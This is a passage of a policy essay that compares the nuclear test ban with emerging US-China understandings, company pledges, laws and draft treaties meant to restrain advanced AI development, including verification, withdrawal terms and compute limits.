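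The period before the CTBT opened for signature suggests what declarations achieved on their own. Between October 1993 and July 1996, China and France carried out 13 tests while the other three nuclear powers carried out none. Neither country has acknowledged a test since. Both had planned to finish their tests before joining, however, so the contrast probably overstates the treaty's effect. The approaching treaty probably gave them a deadline to stop testing, but it also gave them a reason to test sooner.

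Lipson distinguishes real cooperation, in which each government gives something up because it expects the others to do the same, from separate decisions that happen to suit everyone. If no recognised nuclear power currently wants to test, the halt may partly be the second kind, and its length would be weak evidence about the strength of informal promises. To tell the two apart, he suggests looking at reactions to a suspected violation, because people who had an agreement speak of betrayal and not merely surprise. American complaints about Russia and China do sound like betrayal, since the United States accuses both governments of breaking commitments, including a treaty that it has itself declined to ratify.

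### One leader's decision

Supporters of ratification argue that this mixture of formal treaty and informal promises leaves too much to individual leaders. Putin took only four weeks to revoke Russia's ratification, and Trump announced a return to testing in a social media post. Both could act quickly partly because the treaty was not in force, so no other government could invoke its inspection or withdrawal rules against them.

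The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but both superpowers said they would observe it. Lipson recounts that in June 1985 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and reserved the right to respond in proportion. The United States exceeded the treaty's limits the following year. Lipson calls SALT II the only major informal agreement in superpower arms control, which is odd because the 1958 moratorium was also informal. SALT II is still a useful precedent for how compliance can end when a signed treaty depends on each president's policy.

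If the CTBT were in force, a president who accused China of testing would have to explain any failure to request an inspection. Leaving the treaty would require formal notice and might harm relations with the remaining members. Schmidt studied treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with it. Russia probably risked less when it revoked its ratification of the CTBT in 2023, because the United States and China had not ratified the treaty and so could hardly object.

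Even then, one leader could decide to leave. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress, and a later president could try the same with a test ban. The notice period would matter mainly for Russia, which may be able to prepare a test faster than the United States. Without it, Russia would have no obligation to warn other governments.

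## Could informal norms on AI outlast formal agreements?

An informal norm on AI could outlast a treaty if it covered something governments were willing to do, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A norm against building more powerful AI would be much harder to sustain, because most governments would gain far more from a better model than from another nuclear test, and outsiders would find the model harder to detect. So far, no agreement between governments limits how powerful AI can become.

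### What exists in December 2026

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026 and discussed AI at each. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Nobody signed anything (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that neither announcement makes clear which incidents would count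 or what each side would have to report.

Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese analysis, connects the channel with a near miss reported by CNN. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. Neither government has linked the two events, but negotiators met two days after CNN's story. Huxiu adds that they still had to settle who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

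Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at Shenzhen on 19 November but did not define superintelligence, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His statement, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), contains two different rules. Humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but the ban on AI acting alone covers only "major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions.

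Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including one from China, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Some have since loosened their policies. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Time reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 because it saw little use in stopping while competitors went ahead. OpenAI's condition is much like Russia's promise not to test unless others do. Companies can also change their policies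 faster than governments can leave a treaty.

The only binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it, but China did not. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members, and it still lacked them at the start of 2026. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national defence and most research.

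National laws go further. The European Union's AI Act makes companies assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and regulators can order dangerous ones off the European market. China requires security reviews before companies offer many AI services to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Three major proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer.

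| Commitment | Form | Does it restrain development? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Understanding between two leaders | No, only one use of AI |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Spoken, and described by one side | No, only military use |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Matching announcements | No |
| Company safety policies | Voluntary | Sometimes, until the company changes them |
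| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | No |
| EU AI Act | Law | Indirectly, by controlling access to a market |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State law | No, they mostly require disclosure |

American export controls on advanced chips probably slow AI development more than anything in the table, but they are one country's attempt to hold back another. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative kept the controls out of the September talks, and Washington tightened them shortly before the Shenzhen meeting.

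### Two proposals for binding limits

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

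Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and if each one performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would reach the limit only after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

which is about two years. A cheat would therefore need many more chips, and would have more to hide.

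The draft also bans research into better training methods, which is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained at the legal limit would be as capable as one that takes 243 times as much computing today:

3⁵ = 243

Under the draft, an Executive Council would have to approve any inspection of a suspicious site by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union wanted to in 1958. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country a year, the same number the United States asked for in 1960. The draft relies less on these inspections than the test ban negotiators did, because inspectors would also work permanently in the declared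 data centres.

Finke assumes a similar limit on computing but concentrates on how the agreement should end. The treaties Finke surveys include rules for leaving, but none includes specific conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose. Finke therefore proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the limit. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

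| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | CTBT, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Unlimited |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| What the leaver gives up | Its large groups of chips and its equipment for making them | Nothing | Nothing |

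Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement might catch up. In Finke's scenario, the country has bought enough chips and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest that anyone has built a leading data centre is about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If every country able to build advanced AI had joined, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

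Scher and colleagues want to make leaving much harder. A country that left would have to remove or disable its chips under supervision, and other members could use sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes to stop it from building superintelligence. The chip rule matters more than the longer notice period, because a country that kept its chips could spend the year preparing and start training the day after it left. But a great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first, and a threat to bomb those of a nuclear-armed state would be dangerous and hard to believe. The draft's commentary mentions a more promising alternative: the United States and China could let each other install switches that would permanently disable their chips, though each would have to trust the other never to use the switches as a weapon.

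Finke's version would require less but would be easier to lose. Finke expects that, without some way to punish violations, governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke acknowledges that the fixed term also gives companies a date to prepare for. Instead of withdrawing, a government that changed its mind could object to every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Eisenhower's expiry dates gave opponents of his moratorium similar opportunities in 1959.

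### The case for starting informally

Informal steps have advantages in a field that changes as fast as AI. Two leaders can take them without a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and revise them when a new training method makes an old limit meaningless. The leaders can also start before they agree on how dangerous AI is.

Even Scher and colleagues accept that governments will not sign their treaty soon, so they propose reaching it in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration. Secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs would come next, and binding limits later. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a line but not to give notice of training runs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also want Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before they face an emergency (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

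Nuclear history offers some support for this approach. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. For example, the superpowers let inspectors check their intermediate-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. Baker recommended starting with a limited verification system for AI chips that governments could expand quickly, and developing ways to check how companies use chips without exposing their secrets.

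Baker also reported that the strongest systems, including the monitoring network for nuclear tests, had no known major failures. That was a fair summary in 2023. In 2026, the United States publicly alleged that a nuclear test had taken place in June 2020. This is a possible exception, although the alleged test might be too small to count as a major violation.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five other security arrangements and concludes that verification is essential. Its clearest example is the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly developed biological weapons, and defectors later exposed the programme. A treaty that nobody can check may therefore be worse than an informal halt that outsiders can monitor, because it gives its members false confidence.

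Research since then has become much more specific. Baker, and Wasil and colleagues, drew general lessons, while Scher and colleagues have written treaty articles and Finke has asked how such a treaty would end. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggested that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work, before they decide whether to use it. This could appeal to governments that disagree about the danger, since a country can want the ability to stop such work without wanting to stop it.

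Barnett and Scher also describe a form of restraint that needs no promises, in which rival countries hold back because each threatens to sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects. It would work only while each country could see and damage the other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in that situation as high, which seems right.

The main danger of starting with informal norms is that leaders may never negotiate a formal agreement. A vague promise of guardrails could make people feel safer while companies train larger models, much as the Limited Test Ban Treaty calmed the public while underground tests continued.

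### How AI development differs from testing

| Feature | Nuclear testing | Advanced AI development | Effect on restraint in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect a violation | Yes, above about 500 tons | They can see a large data centre, but not what it is doing | Harder |
| Gain from one more step | Small for the United States, larger for China and India | Large, unless the new system is dangerous to its owner | Harder, unless leaders fear the next system |
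| Who can do it | Nine governments | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Easier for now |
| Substitutes | Stockpile stewardship | Existing models, but also research that gets round the limit | Mixed |
| Time until a secret effort pays off | Two to three years for a useful American test | Weeks, for anyone with enough chips | Harder |
| Public stigma | Strong | Weak and divided | Harder, though an accident could change that |

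**Detection.** Unlike an underground explosion, training an AI model takes weeks or months and sends no signal across a border. Large data centres are still hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need

100,000 × 700 W = 70 megawatts

before cooling, and satellites can spot the power lines and the heat. From outside, however, a building that is training a forbidden model may look the same as one answering customers' questions. The nuclear powers have a similar difficulty with experiments close to the zero-yield line, but those experiments have little military value. In AI, the hardest activities to classify could be among the most important. A company might improve an old model with further training, for example, or split a large training run between several sites.

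Another advance in AI could bring military advantages and large profits, and might speed up the research that leads to the next advance. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. At the White House in September, Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten whoever built it. If both governments believed that, restraint would be easier than it was with nuclear testing, because neither would want to go ahead even if the other stopped. Nuclear tests never threatened to wipe out the countries that carried them out. The strength of an AI norm therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about a danger that nobody can safely demonstrate.

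Few organisations can train the most advanced models, and a handful of firms make the chips. This should make an agreement easier to reach than one among dozens of governments. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The two countries could therefore begin a pause by themselves, but they would soon have to bring others in.

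Companies also make agreements harder to keep. Nuclear weapons laboratories work for governments, and even they lobbied hard against test bans. AI companies have private investors and customers, and a US president could not stop them just by making a promise to Xi. That would take a law or an emergency order. But company employees can also expose violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and some of them would probably report a secret project that frightened them.

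An AI pause could leave companies free to sell existing models and build specialised tools, which would protect much of their income, just as stockpile stewardship kept the weapons laboratories busy. But stewardship maintained an old capability without creating a much better one, whereas research into training methods would let companies make more capable models without exceeding the limit on computing. A norm that covered only the size of training runs would therefore do less each year to limit what AI models can do.

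**Speed.** In 1961 the Soviet Union needed about two months to go from a decision to a test. An AI company that already owned the chips could move faster. With 100,000 H100s, a training run 100 times larger than the draft treaty's limit would take

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories behind them, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. The preparation time that makes an American nuclear test slow and conspicuous would largely disappear.

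**Stigma.** Scher and colleagues mention a late-2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but there is little data from most other countries. Fear of AI is also more abstract than fear of fallout was, and many voters use AI every day, whereas they had no personal use for hydrogen bomb tests. A serious accident might change opinion quickly, as Castle Bravo did in 1954, but only if AI had obviously caused it. CNN's story about the cargo ship does not seem to have changed opinion that way.

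### A verbal pause without inspection

The closest AI equivalent to the 1958 nuclear test moratorium would be an announcement by Trump and Xi that neither country would train a model larger than those it already has, without inspections. Unlike the moratorium, this would require both leaders to control private companies, so it could not last long without domestic orders backed by penalties.

Each government would also need a fair idea of what the other was doing. Satellites, chip sales and informants might reveal a new project that needed hundreds of thousands of chips, but they would be much less likely to show that an existing data centre had switched from serving customers to training models.

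An AI pause would also be vulnerable to what Khrushchev did in 1961, when he prepared tests in secret and then resumed them openly. Companies could collect data, improve their methods and wait for permission to start. Their rivals could prepare too, which might help the pause survive. In the simple repeated game described earlier, a side gains less from breaking a halt if the other can respond quickly. That deterrent would fail if a lead of a few months let one side's AI speed up its own research so much that the other side could not catch up.

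A verbal pause could therefore last if neither side expected a short lead to be decisive, or if both feared what they would build. Neither seems to be true of Trump's government in 2026. A pause might still give the two sides a year or two to negotiate something stronger. The leaders would do better to leave out an expiry date and to say in advance what each side would do if it suspected the other of cheating.

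### A signed treaty that never takes effect

The CTBT's monitoring works reasonably well although the treaty is not in force, because most of it happens at a distance. Governments could collect some information about AI in the same way, using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales figures. But checking how somebody uses the chips requires people or devices inside the data center. Such checks are closer to the CTBT's on-site inspections, which no country can demand until the treaty enters into force.

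Restraint could continue under a treaty in this condition only if the United States and China admitted inspectors voluntarily. The Soviet Union voluntarily admitted American seismologists in 1986, but a permanent foreign presence in a company's most valuable data centre would be a much larger concession. Baker's proposed methods for inspecting chips without revealing secrets would make that presence easier to accept, so governments could usefully fund this work now.

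The limits would also have to change during the wait. The CTBT has been open for signature for 30 years, and its ban on explosions means almost the same today as it did in 1996. A computing limit would go out of date much sooner. If training methods kept improving by a factor of three a year, then after ten years a limit written today would allow models that would now take about 59,000 times as much computing:

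3¹⁰ = 59,049

Scher and colleagues would let a technical body adjust the details of their treaty without new ratification. A treaty awaiting US Senate approval would need a similar mechanism that worked from the day of signature. It could also take effect once the United States and China had both ratified it, rather than requiring ratification by 44 specific states as the CTBT does, so that only those two countries could delay it.

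Even with all this, an AI treaty would lack a large advantage that the CTBT had, which is that most of its signatories had little wish to test. An unratified AI treaty would have to restrain companies that very much wanted to continue developing AI.

### A treaty that a major party leaves

Restraint sometimes continues after the formal arrangement breaks down. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. There were no inspections by then, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. They also discuss the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political agreement that the United States left in 2018. Iran complied at first, then gradually stopped as American sanctions grew heavier.

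In both cases the remaining restraint was easier to maintain because nobody could gain a decisive advantage within a few months. Large nuclear arsenals already deterred each other, and Iran was still some way from a bomb. An AI treaty would leave less time to respond. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States left and resumed training, China would fall further behind unless it resumed as well, and it would know this as soon as it received the notice.

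The effect of a withdrawal would depend heavily on which country left. The superpowers could keep the Limited Test Ban Treaty while France and China tested in the atmosphere, because those two countries were well behind them. Similarly, the United States and China might keep an AI agreement after a weaker country left, at least while they could limit its supply of chips. If one of the two leaders left, the other would probably remain in the agreement only if it thought the departure was mainly political and saw no sign of a large new training run. Inspectors would have to stay long enough to show that there was none, or the two governments would need another way to reassure each other.

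Some informal arrangements could outlast a treaty. An incident channel is easy to keep open, and both countries would have more reason to use it after a treaty failed. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons could also last, since neither leader has much reason to hand that control to a machine. If governments adopted Finke's treaty and let it expire after five years, both arrangements could easily still be in place, but neither would stop a company from training a larger model.
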